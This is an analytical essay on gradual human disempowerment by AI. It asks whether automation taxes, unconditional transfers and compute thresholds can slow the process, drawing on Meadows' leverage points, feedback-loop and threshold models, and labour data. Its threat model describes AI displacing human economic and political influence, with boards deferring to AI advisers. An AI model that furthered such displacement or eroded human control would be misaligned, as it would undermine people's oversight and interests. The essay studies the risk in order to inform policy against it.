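# Can changing policy numbers slow human disempowerment by AI? Automation taxes, transfer levels and compute thresholds

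## How human influence could shrink, and where policy numbers enter

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in the roles that gave them that influence. It can happen without a sudden takeover, as a side effect of firms, ministries and households handing work to AI for ordinary reasons such as cost.

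Governments that want to slow such a process mostly use parameters, meaning numbers that set how strongly or how fast a part of a system acts. Three matter here. The first is the rate of an automation tax, a tax on using machines or AI in place of workers. The second is the level of an unconditional cash transfer, which people receive without having to work or to spend it in a particular way. The third is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which an AI model or its developer has legal duties. The systems analyst Donella Meadows thought that such numbers rarely change how a system behaves. Whether she is right about these three depends on how people would lose influence.

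### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. As co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." An employer has to offer enough to keep its staff. A government needs the taxes people pay out of their wages, soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders and a public that mostly complies, and each of these people can refuse.

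The US economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues report that payments for labour come to about 60% of gross domestic product and consumer spending to about 70%. The figures overlap because one measures the economy by income and the other by expenditure. Firms pay wages to households, which spend most of that money on what firms sell. If AI does the work more cheaply, households lose those wages. They then have less leverage from withholding their labour and, unless money reaches them some other way, less to spend.

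Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system schemes or disobeys. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a corporate board that overrules its AI advisers. The share price plummets because the advisers had the better strategy. Boards that defer to their AI advisers do better, and their competitors copy them.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that output triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 90, but their share of all income halves, and with it their weight in deciding what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and people could live through it in considerable comfort. If labour's share fell to 10% instead, workers would earn 30, half of what they started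 with. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs, for instance because automated industries outbid them for land and energy. A large enough cash payment could prevent absolute disempowerment but leave relative disempowerment unchanged, since people who live on a payment have no power over whoever sets it.

### Stocks, flows and loops

The argument rests on feedback, and a savings account illustrates the basic terms. The balance is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Deposits, interest and withdrawals are flows, which raise or lower the stock.

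Interest creates a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes in which a change feeds back to make itself larger. At 5% a year, 1,000 dollars earn 50 dollars, the resulting 1,050 earn 52.50, and the yearly gain keeps growing. If the owner also withdraws half of any balance above 1,000 dollars each year, the withdrawals create a balancing loop, in which a change feeds back to make itself smaller. She withdraws more as the balance rises, so the account grows only until withdrawals match interest, at about 1,111 dollars.

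The 5% and the half are parameters. Raise the interest rate to 6% and the balance settles at about 1,136 dollars, a little higher, with the same two loops at work. (Had she spent only 4% of the excess, the balance would have grown without end, so a parameter can on occasion decide which loop wins.)

### The loop between the economy and politics

Gradual disempowerment has several reinforcing loops, some of which involve culture. The loop between AI profits and political influence matters most for taxes, transfers and compute thresholds.

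When an insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI, part of the old wage bill goes to the company that sells the AI, and the insurer keeps part as profit. Profit pays for lobbyists, campaign donations and advertising. It also brings influence indirectly, because a government that relies on an industry for growth and revenue has reason to keep it content. The industry uses its influence to win rules that favour further automation, such as a faster tax write-off for AI spending, or permission for software to make decisions previously reserved by law for a licensed person. These rules make it cheap or legal for more firms to replace staff. AI profits rise again, and the cycle repeats from a higher level of profit.

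Meanwhile, the opposing side weakens because the former claims handlers cannot strike, pay no union dues and pay less income tax. Politicians therefore have fewer reasons to listen to them.

The lay summary of *Position* describes the same loop, in which companies use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and so gain still more economic power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a separate review, also warns that AI owners could turn economic power into political power, which could then increase their economic power. The agreement shows that this reasoning is common in the field, but it adds no evidence about how strong the loop is. Kulveit and colleagues also describe mechanisms and feedback loops without measuring them. Nobody can yet say how much influence a billion dollars of AI profit buys, or how much automation that influence then causes.

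The three policy numbers act at different places on this loop.

| Number | Where it acts | What happens when governments move it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax rate | Between automation and AI profit | A higher rate leaves less profit from each replaced task and makes some replacements not worth doing |
| Transfer level | On the households that lose wages, outside the chain of AI profit | A higher payment keeps up their spending, and perhaps their capacity to organise and vote against rules that favour automation |
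| Compute threshold | Between AI profit and the next, more capable model | A lower threshold brings more models under legal duties, which may delay their release or attach conditions to it |

AI companies reinvest profit in training larger models, which can take on tasks that earlier ones could not. A compute threshold affects this investment, but it does not affect how an insurer uses a model already on sale. Unlike the compute threshold and the automation tax, the transfer level does not act on the reinforcing loop. If it helps, it does so by strengthening a balancing loop in which people who lose work object and their objections change the rules. To do this, they need time, money and some reason to think that politicians will respond.

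The tax rate, payment level and threshold in the three rows are themselves rules, so political influence can change them. A company that profits from automation has an interest in a low tax rate and a high compute threshold. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxing AI among their proposals, but they regard limits on AI as stopgaps. According to the lay summary, no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping human disempowerment.

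### Where the argument is contested

80,000 Hours recommends more work on the problem, though it says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. Critics are more doubtful, and two of their objections directly concern policy numbers.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose economic power, because people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with enough computing power can make more copies. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that every human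 losing power even though developers have solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments on the same essay that ownership and taxation both depend on the state. Property rights look stable in Britain or America because governments enforce them, and people who live on dividends and redistributed taxes would depend much more on that enforcement continuing. Davidson asked why it would matter more than it does today, when property already depends entirely on the state. The best answer seems to be that wages are a fallback. Someone who loses her savings can still eat if she can work, but may not if savings were all she had. Kulveit added that people can own an income in name but have little say over it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue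 and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a good deal of say over the money, while the present king has almost none. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost that say through civil war, an execution and a deposition rather than gradually.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests, since Davidson also expects states to lose much of their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no value. For somebody without capital, it makes little difference whether power goes to AI systems or to a few hundred owners. But his objection establishes that the outcome depends on who holds the capital and whether governments can tax it, and a tax rate could affect both.

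The other objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas he would expect people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as they have over earlier technologies. In the terms used above, he is saying that the account leaves out the balancing loops. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate something like this in their lay summary, which asks whether humans would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures spill over from one system to another. For example, people who try to protect their economic position through the state find companies already influencing it. That is a reason to expect weaker resistance than Jedlička hopes for, but it doesn't settle which loops would dominate. That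 depends on the loops' relative strengths, which neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues have measured.

### What employment data show so far

The chain begins with AI replacing workers, which statisticians can at least look for. By the end of 2026, they had found signs of it in particular occupations but little evidence of it in the labour market as a whole.

The signs are clearest in hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing recruitment in the United States without raising unemployment. French vacancy data point the same way. The credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs compared occupations within the same sector by how exposed their tasks are to AI. By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure in France went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since the launch of ChatGPT (IT-Online,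 *AI and employment*, 2026). The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. In France the gap appeared at every level of experience, which counts against the common view that only beginners are affected. The researchers say their results do not establish a causal link.

Other studies have found less definite effects. The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 showed no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys up to August 2026 and found hiring and job separations mostly within their historical range. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for them, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little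 evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the jobs where it could more easily replace workers. Over a longer period, a RAND dissertation, *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), found faster employment growth in the more exposed American occupations, but its data stop in 2023, when generative AI had barely reached most workplaces.

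Layoff counts are weaker evidence, though they make larger headlines. US employers cited AI in 121,401 job cuts announced between January and October 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). These figures rely on employers' unverified reasons for planned cuts and vary widely from month to month, with 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US corporate job cuts since May 2023 to AI, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), a small number in a country with more than 150 million people in work. The same article cites an OECD survey in which employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it.

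So the data do not show AI displacing labour on the scale the argument requires. They do not refute the argument either, because Kulveit and colleagues describe what would happen once AI outcompetes people in almost all roles, which has not happened. Employment is also only a proxy for human influence. A country could keep nearly everyone in work while AI systems took over the important decisions, and job statistics would barely reflect the change. Kulveit and colleagues call for direct measures of human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, which researchers have yet to develop.

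## Meadows' case against relying on numbers, and her exception

Meadows explained her doubts about policy numbers in *Leverage Points*, a 1999 essay that ranks twelve places to intervene in a system. A leverage point is a place where a small change can greatly alter how the whole system behaves. She ranked numbers, including subsidies, taxes and standards, last. Meadows had trained at MIT under Jay Forrester, who built computer models of feedback in cities and the world economy. She wrote the first version of the list during a meeting about new global trade rules, exasperated by how weak the proposed safeguards seemed.

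### What Meadows claimed

Meadows compared a system to a bathtub. Parameters determine how far and how fast the taps and drain open, and most political argument is about these settings. Her main example is the US national debt. Congress and the president fight over tax rates and spending levels, but the debt grows under either party, only at different speeds. She counted replacing politicians as a parameter change too, since the new ones control the same taps under the same rules and goals.

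In the 1999 essay, Meadows wrote that 99 percent of attention goes to parameters. The figure was rhetorical, as her revisions suggest. It was 95 percent in the 1997 version, which Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted in 2015, and the edited version in the magazine *Solutions* has no percentage.

Researchers who have counted how many interventions change numbers find a large share, but nothing close to 99 percent. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, reviewed 301 empirical papers on making food and energy systems more sustainable. They classed 41% of interventions as changes to parameters, even though their category combined the bottom three entries of Meadows' list. That figure reflects what academics study. Closer to politics, Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems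 thinking?*, coded the plans of ten English councils and found that most of the proposed actions were changes to numbers. Their category also included staffing and skills, which inflates the count somewhat.

Meadows accepted that parameters can matter, above all in the short term and to anyone "standing directly in the flow". A household that receives 600 dollars a month instead of 400 is better off whatever happens to the economy around it. But she denied that changing a number usually changes how a system behaves. In the 1997 version she wrote that parameter changes rarely restart a stagnant system, steady a volatile one or slow one that is growing out of control.

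*Drivers of sustainability transformations* quotes Meadows' definition of a system as things interconnected so that they produce "their own pattern of behaviour over time". In the savings account described earlier, a higher interest rate did not change this pattern, because the balance still settled, though at a higher level.

### When a number has power

Meadows allowed that a parameter becomes a leverage point when it enters a range that sets off something higher on her list. Her several examples work in different ways.

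Some numbers control the gain of a reinforcing loop, which is how much change the loop returns for each unit of change put into it. Meadows gives interest rates and birth rates as examples. Flu, an example from elsewhere in her essay, is perhaps clearer. An outbreak grows if each patient infects slightly more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects slightly fewer. Meadows thought lowering the gain of a reinforcing loop usually achieves more than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it.

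Other numbers are goals. Turning a thermostat from 18 degrees to 22 leaves the boiler, sensor and wiring unchanged, but the system now heats the room to a different temperature.

Finally, a system may sit on what Meadows called a chaotic edge, where a tiny change in a number tips it from order into apparent disorder. In Forrester's world model, raising the growth rate of capital far enough made the economy oscillate, and raising it slightly further made it chaotic. She added that this happened only at unrealistic rates, equivalent to the economy doubling within a year. This case, which the *Solutions* version omits, has the least bearing on taxes, transfers and compute thresholds.

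Meadows warned that critical values are "not nearly as common as people seem to think they are". She argued that most systems stay well away from them, through evolution or design. This argument is stronger for old systems than for new ones. A fishery or a banking system that ran close to a critical value would probably have collapsed or changed by now. An economy in which AI does most of the work has no such record of survival, so we can't tell from her argument whether its tax rates and payment levels would be close to critical values.

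The exception also makes her claim hard to refute. In the same passage, she cites interest rates both as a number that has failed to end business cycles and as an example of a number with power. She ranks goals near the top of her list, yet a goal can be a number. If a tax rate changed how an economy behaves, a defender of Meadows could always reply that it had set off something higher on the list. The claim becomes testable only if an analyst specifies beforehand which loop a number acts on and the range in which the number should make a difference.

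### Her examples since 1999

Meadows supported the claim with everyday cases, including air quality in Los Angeles, interest rates and caps on campaign contributions. More than 25 years have passed, which is long enough to check how those cases turned out.

#### Los Angeles air

Meadows wrote that after decades of the world's strictest pollution standards, the air in Los Angeles was less dirty but not clean. That is still a fair description. South Coast AQMD (2026), the regional air regulator, concedes that the area remains among the worst in the country for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, but reports a long-term fall in unhealthy days and some of the lowest ozone levels on record in 2025. The region then had its smoggiest January to May in a decade, with 39 days above the federal ozone limit on preliminary data, according to the Miami Herald's *LA region begins the year with the smoggiest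 first 5 months* (2026).

Trends have also differed by pollutant. Kandel (2024), in the blog post *ozone cleanup progress in calif south coast air basin a mixed bag*, compared 2015 with 2023. Days above the federal ozone limit rose from 113 to 117, while days above the fine-particle limit at the worst site fell from 39 to 6.

Comparing day counts over long periods can mislead because the federal government has tightened the ozone limit, to 75 parts per billion in 2008 and 70 in 2015. Neighboring Ventura County had four days above the 2008 limit in 2024 but 13 above the 2015 limit, according to the Ventura County Air Pollution Control District's *Local Air Quality Trends*. South Coast AQMD's *Ozone Air Quality Comparison* lists 120 days over an even looser limit in the Los Angeles basin in 2003, so a similar count in 2023 under the stricter limit means cleaner air.

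Meadows implied that the standards failed to change behaviour, which is true if that means producing clean air. But they may well have changed the pattern over time, because a city whose smog declines over decades behaves differently from one whose smog grows with its traffic. The ozone limit also works as a goal, which puts it within her exception. The California Air Resources Board (2022) explains that the region's official plan must use modelling to show whether its pollution controls will bring ozone down to 0.070 parts per million (the same 70 parts per billion) by a deadline. We cannot use the air record to separate the effect of the exact limit from that of the duty to plan for it.

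#### Interest rates and business cycles

Meadows wrote that changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rate had not made business cycles go away, and they still haven't. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, lists three between 1999 and 2025, in 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020, although the COVID-19 pandemic caused the last.

But even if all recessions were of the ordinary kind, we could learn little from them about how much the interest rate affects the economy. A central bank cuts its rate when the economy weakens and raises it when inflation climbs. The better it does this, the steadier the economy looks and the more the rate moves, so someone comparing the two might conclude that the rate has no effect. In the same way, someone might conclude that a boiler doesn't heat a room because it burns more gas on cold days while the room stays at 20 degrees.

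In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to above 5%. Inflation fell from about 9% to about 3% without a recession, but economists disagree about how much of that fall came from the higher rate and how much from recovering supplies of goods and energy. The rate may therefore have changed the depth and length of downturns without ending the business cycle. Delay, which Meadows also discusses, helps explain why the cycle persists. She once used a hotel shower whose temperature took a minute to respond to the tap, and she kept overshooting between hot and cold. Interest rates take much longer to affect hiring and prices, so a strong response at the wrong time could make the swings larger.

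#### Caps on campaign contributions

Meadows wrote that no cap on campaign contributions cleans up politics. Since then, US courts have mostly removed limits on political money, so there has been no proper test of what a tighter cap would do. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down bans on corporate political spending in 2010, a limit on a donor's total giving to federal candidates in 2014, and a cap on using later contributions to repay candidates' loans to their own campaigns in 2022. In June 2026 it removed the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates.

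Some caps remain, but donors can now get around them by giving through parties. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*, an individual can give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election but can give a national party committee $44,300 a year, which the party can in effect pass on to campaigns. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties* (2026) notes that the ruling does not affect how much individuals may give to parties. Lowering the $3,500 limit would therefore do little while donors can still give more through parties.

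This example favours Meadows more than the other two do. The decisive change came from the court's reading of the constitution, a rule that ranks above any particular cap. Republican party committees and two candidates, including JD Vance, brought the case because the cap restrained them, and the Senate committee later told supporters that the side with more money would gain more. Still, they spent years in court to remove a number, which suggests that it had been limiting what someone could do.

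### The number and the arrangement around it

Meadows put taxes and standards under numbers, but she put incentives and constraints under rules, which rank much higher, even though a tax is an incentive and a standard is a constraint. Later researchers have drawn the line in different places. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* treats the share of land under protection as a parameter, and the right of species to persist as part of the system's design. *Factors influencing antimicrobial resistance in the European food system* classes new standards and regulations as shallow interventions, which puts creating a regulatory regime in the same category as slightly adjusting an existing one.

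Creating a tax, a payment or a reporting duty changes the rules, and often changes who knows what, while adjusting a rate afterwards changes a parameter. Meadows gave a good example of the first kind of change. In 1986 the US government required factories to report their emissions of hazardous air pollutants publicly. The law set no limit or fine, so there was no rate to raise or lower, but by her account emissions had fallen 40% by 1990.

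Suppose a country introduces an automation tax of 1%. Its legislature has to define what counts as automation, firms have to report how much of it they use, and officials have to check the reports. The government gains a record of which firms are replacing workers, even if 1% is too little to change any firm's decision. When a later government raises the rate to 3%, it uses the same definitions, forms and officials.

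| Instrument | What creating it changes | What moving its number changes | How the number might gain leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Rules on who owes tax, and information about who automates | The cost of replacing a worker | By lowering the gain of the loop between AI profit and political influence |
| Unconditional cash transfer | Rules on who may receive money without working | Household income | By strengthening people's capacity to resist, which is a balancing loop |
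| Compute threshold | Rules for developers and, where they must report, information about their models | Which models and developers the duties cover | By switching the duties on for models near the line |

Meadows would probably have expected more from the tax rate than from the transfer level. She described antipoverty programmes as weak balancing loops opposing strong reinforcing ones, and thought it more effective to weaken the reinforcing loops directly, for instance through progressive income and inheritance taxes. She also saw that the wealthy may use their influence to weaken such taxes. But her preference came from experience with models of other systems, and it doesn't show that an automation tax would reduce the gain of the reinforcing loops enough to matter.

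The compute threshold fits the distinction between parameters and rules less neatly because its number determines where a rule applies. If a government lowers the threshold from just above a planned model's compute to just below it, the developer takes on new duties, so changing the parameter also changes the rules that developer must follow. The change has no direct effect on companies without a model near the threshold.

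The size of an adjustment is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) makes the same argument about AI regulation in general, because reinforcing loops can amplify a small change and balancing loops can neutralise a large one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) proposes principles for choosing the risk thresholds that should trigger intervention. Both works argue from complex systems theory, which gives a reason to look for critical values but does not supply them.

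## When a small change in a number reverses a trend

Meadows thought a number could become powerful if it controlled the gain of a reinforcing loop, and this part of her exception can be stated precisely. The critical value of the gain is 1. Near 1, a change of a few hundredths can completely alter the outcome, but the same change further away has little effect.

### How loop gain works

Suppose a new rule brings AI companies an extra 100 million dollars of profit a year. They spend part of it on lobbying and win further rules worth another 50 million a year. This feedback loop returned half of the original amount, so its gain, g, is 0.5. If the gain stays the same, the next round adds 25 million, the one after that 12.5 million, and the total approaches 200 million a year.

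When the gain g is below 1, the total is the first push divided by (1 − g), which is twice the push at g = 0.5 and ten times the push at g = 0.9. When g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows until something outside the loop stops it, such as companies running out of tasks to automate.

Now suppose a tax lowers the gain by a tenth. The effect depends on where the gain started.

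| Gain before the tax | Total from a push of 100 million | Gain after the tax | Total after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 million | 0.45 | 182 million |
| 0.90 | 1,000 million | 0.81 | 526 million |
| 1.05 | No limit | 0.945 | 1,818 million |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any loop of this kind. The tax reduces the total by 9% in the first row and by almost half in the second. In the third, it turns runaway growth into a large but finite increase.

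Many real reinforcing loops have a gain well below 1. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Arctic sea ice. One degree of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water underneath absorbs enough sunlight to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. The gain is therefore 0.3 to 0.5, and by the formula each initial degree becomes roughly 1.4 to 2 degrees. The loop increases the warming but does not make it run away. The same could be true of the loop between AI profit and political influence, and a gain of 0.3 there would require a much milder response than a gain of 1.05.

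### A model with a threshold

A model needs a threshold to explain why the same policy might work early and fail late, because loop gain does not explain this. The model below is illustrative, and nobody has calibrated it to data.

Let h stand for human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let it change at the rate

h(1 − h)(h − θ)

where θ, the Greek letter theta, is a threshold between 0 and 1. The first two factors slow all change near the extremes. The third decides the direction. When h is above θ, people have enough influence to win rules that protect it, and h rises towards 1. When h is below θ, their losses make further losses easier, and h falls towards 0. Suppose that policy sets the threshold, so that a stronger policy puts θ at 0.45 and a weaker one at 0.55.

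| Human influence h | Rate of change at θ = 0.45 | Rate of change at θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.0405 | +0.0315 |
| 0.5 | +0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 0.2 | −0.0400 | −0.0560 |

At h = 0.5, weakening the policy turns recovery into decline. At h = 0.9, the same change slows the recovery by about a fifth, and an observer would reasonably conclude that the number hardly matters. At h = 0.2, influence declines under either policy. Restoring the threshold θ to 0.45 slows the decline, but only a value below 0.2 would reverse it.

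Suppose a government lets θ rise to 0.55 when h is 0.5. Influence falls slowly at first and takes about 2.8 units of time to reach 0.45. The government can undo its mistake by restoring the old policy only until then. By that point people have lost just a tenth of the influence they started with, which a rough measure could easily miss. After about 8.5 units h has dropped to 0.2 and the loss is obvious even without a precise index, but a government that waited for such clear evidence would act too late.

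Systems researchers call this asymmetry hysteresis. To undo a change, the setting has to move back well past the point where the change happened. Abrams and colleagues give the example of a shallow lake that fertiliser run-off has turned cloudy with algae. To clear the water, managers typically have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it clouded over, or dredge out the sediment.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Its threshold is built into the equation, and the equation never changes, whereas people can found parties, rewrite constitutions or revolt. Abrams and colleagues rate the persistence of social changes as moderate because collective action can potentially reverse them. This is less reassuring for gradual disempowerment than for most social changes, because gradual disempowerment includes losing the capacity for collective action. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes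 the end state as permanent.

The model also holds everything except θ constant, but Abrams and colleagues describe several complications that would matter in practice. A shock can push a system over a fixed threshold. For example, a recession might cut h from 0.5 to 0.44 while θ stays at 0.45. A change can also come too fast for a system that would have coped with the same change over a longer period. And the threshold usually depends on several conditions. The Amazon rainforest might survive 50% deforestation in one climate and collapse at 20% in another. Similarly, the critical tax rate may depend on the price of AI, the size of transfers and the strength of unions at the time.

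### Crowds and conventions

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one rioter because nobody would be willing to be second.

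He found a similar jump in a more natural crowd, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread without changing the average, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Then, at a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes and voting as well as riots. A worker deciding whether to strike looks at how many colleagues have already committed, because a small group of strikers is easy to punish. A policy that makes striking less risky for a few of the more willing workers could therefore achieve more than one that slightly reassures everybody. It could also achieve nothing if there are still too few strikers at some later point for the next worker to join.

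His checks show that the full cascade is easily disrupted. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, over half end with one rioter or none. When he let people give more weight to what their friends were doing, the cascade usually collapsed to a single rioter. The crowd with the gap was much steadier, rarely producing more than five to ten rioters. So in this model, a small change prevents a mass movement more dependably than it starts one. That is discouraging for anyone relying on popular resistance as the balancing loop.

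Granovetter had no data to test his model. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested a related idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired participants at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

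In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and in each of them most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

This is good evidence that thresholds exist in real groups. The researchers stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and that the experiment left out the attachment people ordinarily have to established habits. A larger difference is that nobody in the experiment had a stake in which name won, and everyone did best by agreeing. An insurer that profits from replacing its staff has no such common interest with them, and it will spend money to keep the convention that suits it.

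### British coal and Norwegian cars

The best-known cases in which a government changed a number and a trend accelerated sharply come from climate policy. Sharpe and Lenton (2021) describe two of them in *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals*.

Britain introduced a tax of £9 per tonne of carbon dioxide from power stations in April 2013 and doubled it to £18 in April 2015. Generators paid this on top of the price of permits in the European Union's emissions trading scheme. Coal emits more carbon than gas for the same electricity, so at a high enough carbon price gas becomes the cheaper fuel. From late 2015 to 2018, the combined British price was above that switching point. Power systems use cheaper plants first, so gas plants ran before coal plants, which ran for fewer hours and earned less. In the rest of the EU, carbon prices passed the switching point for only a few months,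 in 2017.

If gas had become more expensive in 2016, the order of coal and gas would have reversed again. But coal stations that had been barely profitable started to lose money, and their owners closed and demolished them. British coal use fell by about 75% in around five years. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance's *What do the world's fastest transitions to low carbon power and transport have in common?*, coal fell from 40% of British electricity to almost none in eight years.

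In Norway, the number was the difference in price between an electric car and a petrol car after tax. Norway taxes petrol cars heavily enough that most electric models cost less to buy than similar petrol ones. Electric cars made up 54% of new sales there in 2020, according to The Independent, when their share worldwide was about 2% to 3%. Sharpe and Lenton compared 18 European countries and found that the electric share did not rise in proportion to the cost advantage. Norway's policy was only somewhat stronger than its neighbours', but its electric share was more than ten times that of almost any other country.

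Neither case isolates the effect of the number. British coal use was already falling because of renewables and air-quality rules, and the price of gas mattered as much as the tax. Norway had many other policies in favour of electric cars, and comparing countries cannot separate the effect of price from that of chargers or incomes. Sharpe and Lenton acknowledge that such supporting policies matter. They also say Norway could slide back towards petrol cars if it withdrew its support, at least until electric cars cost no more than petrol ones without help from taxes or subsidies.

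It is also debatable whether the British case involved a tipping point in the sense used here. Gas can become cheaper than coal without any feedback loop taking over, and the switch lasted because coal plants were demolished. A carbon tax can therefore have a large and durable effect by crossing a price threshold, even if no loop has a gain above 1. An automation tax might work similarly, because a firm's choice between a worker and an AI system also depends on which costs less. The tax might change many such choices at once and still leave the loop between profit and political influence unchanged.

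### Are social tipping points over-diagnosed?

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that researchers apply the term "tipping point" to too many different things, including the collapse of an ocean current, the price of clean energy and the amount of food people throw away. The word "point" suggests a precise value, but often nobody has found one, and it may not exist. In some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves this way, no particular level of emissions is the threshold.

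Kopp and colleagues think the problem is worse for societies. What looks like a sudden change often has causes that built up over decades, and an account centred on the last small push leaves most of them out. People usually go on contesting the result, so we can judge only much later whether it was irreversible. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling originally used tipping to explain why American neighbourhoods went from mostly white to mostly Black once a certain share of residents was not white, but later evidence has put even that account in dispute. Kopp and colleagues add that talk of harmful tipping points can make an outcome seem inevitable. The same risk applies to gradual disempowerment, because people who believe the threshold has passed may stop resisting while resistance would still work.

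Abrams and colleagues accept much of this and propose counting a change as tipping only if it has a threshold and a self-reinforcing loop strong enough to sustain it, and if it persists after the original cause has gone. They exclude the spread of smartphones, which had strong loops and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They answer the complaint about precision by treating thresholds as boundaries that shift with conditions, and argue that uncertainty about where a boundary lies is a reason for caution. Abrams's co-authors include Manjana Milkoreit, who warned in 2022 about overuse of the idea in social research, and Timothy Lenton, who helped to popularise it and co-wrote the paper on coal and cars.

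The stricter test is an improvement, but Abrams and colleagues apply it unevenly. They count electric cars as a case of tipping and cite the S-shaped adoption curve as evidence of a threshold. Most successful products follow that curve, whether or not there was a threshold. When they compare different kinds of system, they also rate threshold behaviour as weakest in societies, because people can see a threshold coming and move it.

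Both sides could agree that the main practical difficulty is finding a threshold before crossing it. Sharpe and Lenton say they identified the British and Norwegian cases in retrospect, but they argue that others could find similar points in advance by looking for the price at which a clean technology undercuts a dirty one. This seems right for prices. An analyst with fuel prices and plant efficiencies could have calculated the British switching price in 2012. The same method would help to find the minimum rate below which a tax has no effect. It would not help to find the level of AI profit at which companies' influence starts to sustain itself, because that level is not a price.

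### What it would take to find one

To find a tipping point in human disempowerment, researchers would first have to measure human influence repeatedly over many years. In the model above, the measure would have to distinguish 0.50 from 0.45 to be useful in time. For now, the nearest substitutes are job figures and labour's share of income.

Researchers would also need to estimate loop gain by tracing how a change in AI profit affects lobbying, then rules, then automation, and finally profit again. They would need cases in which profit changed for an unrelated reason, such as a court ruling or a chip shortage, and then several years of data on what followed. Seeing profit and influence rise together would not be enough, because each is supposed to cause the other.

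The threshold would be harder to establish. The evidence would have to show that the direction of change depends on the policy number at some levels of human influence but not at others. Researchers could compare countries, but most countries buy AI from the same few companies, so their experiences are not independent. Confirming hysteresis would require observing a country where human influence fell after the government weakened its policy and did not recover after the government restored it. No government should risk that loss just to run a test.

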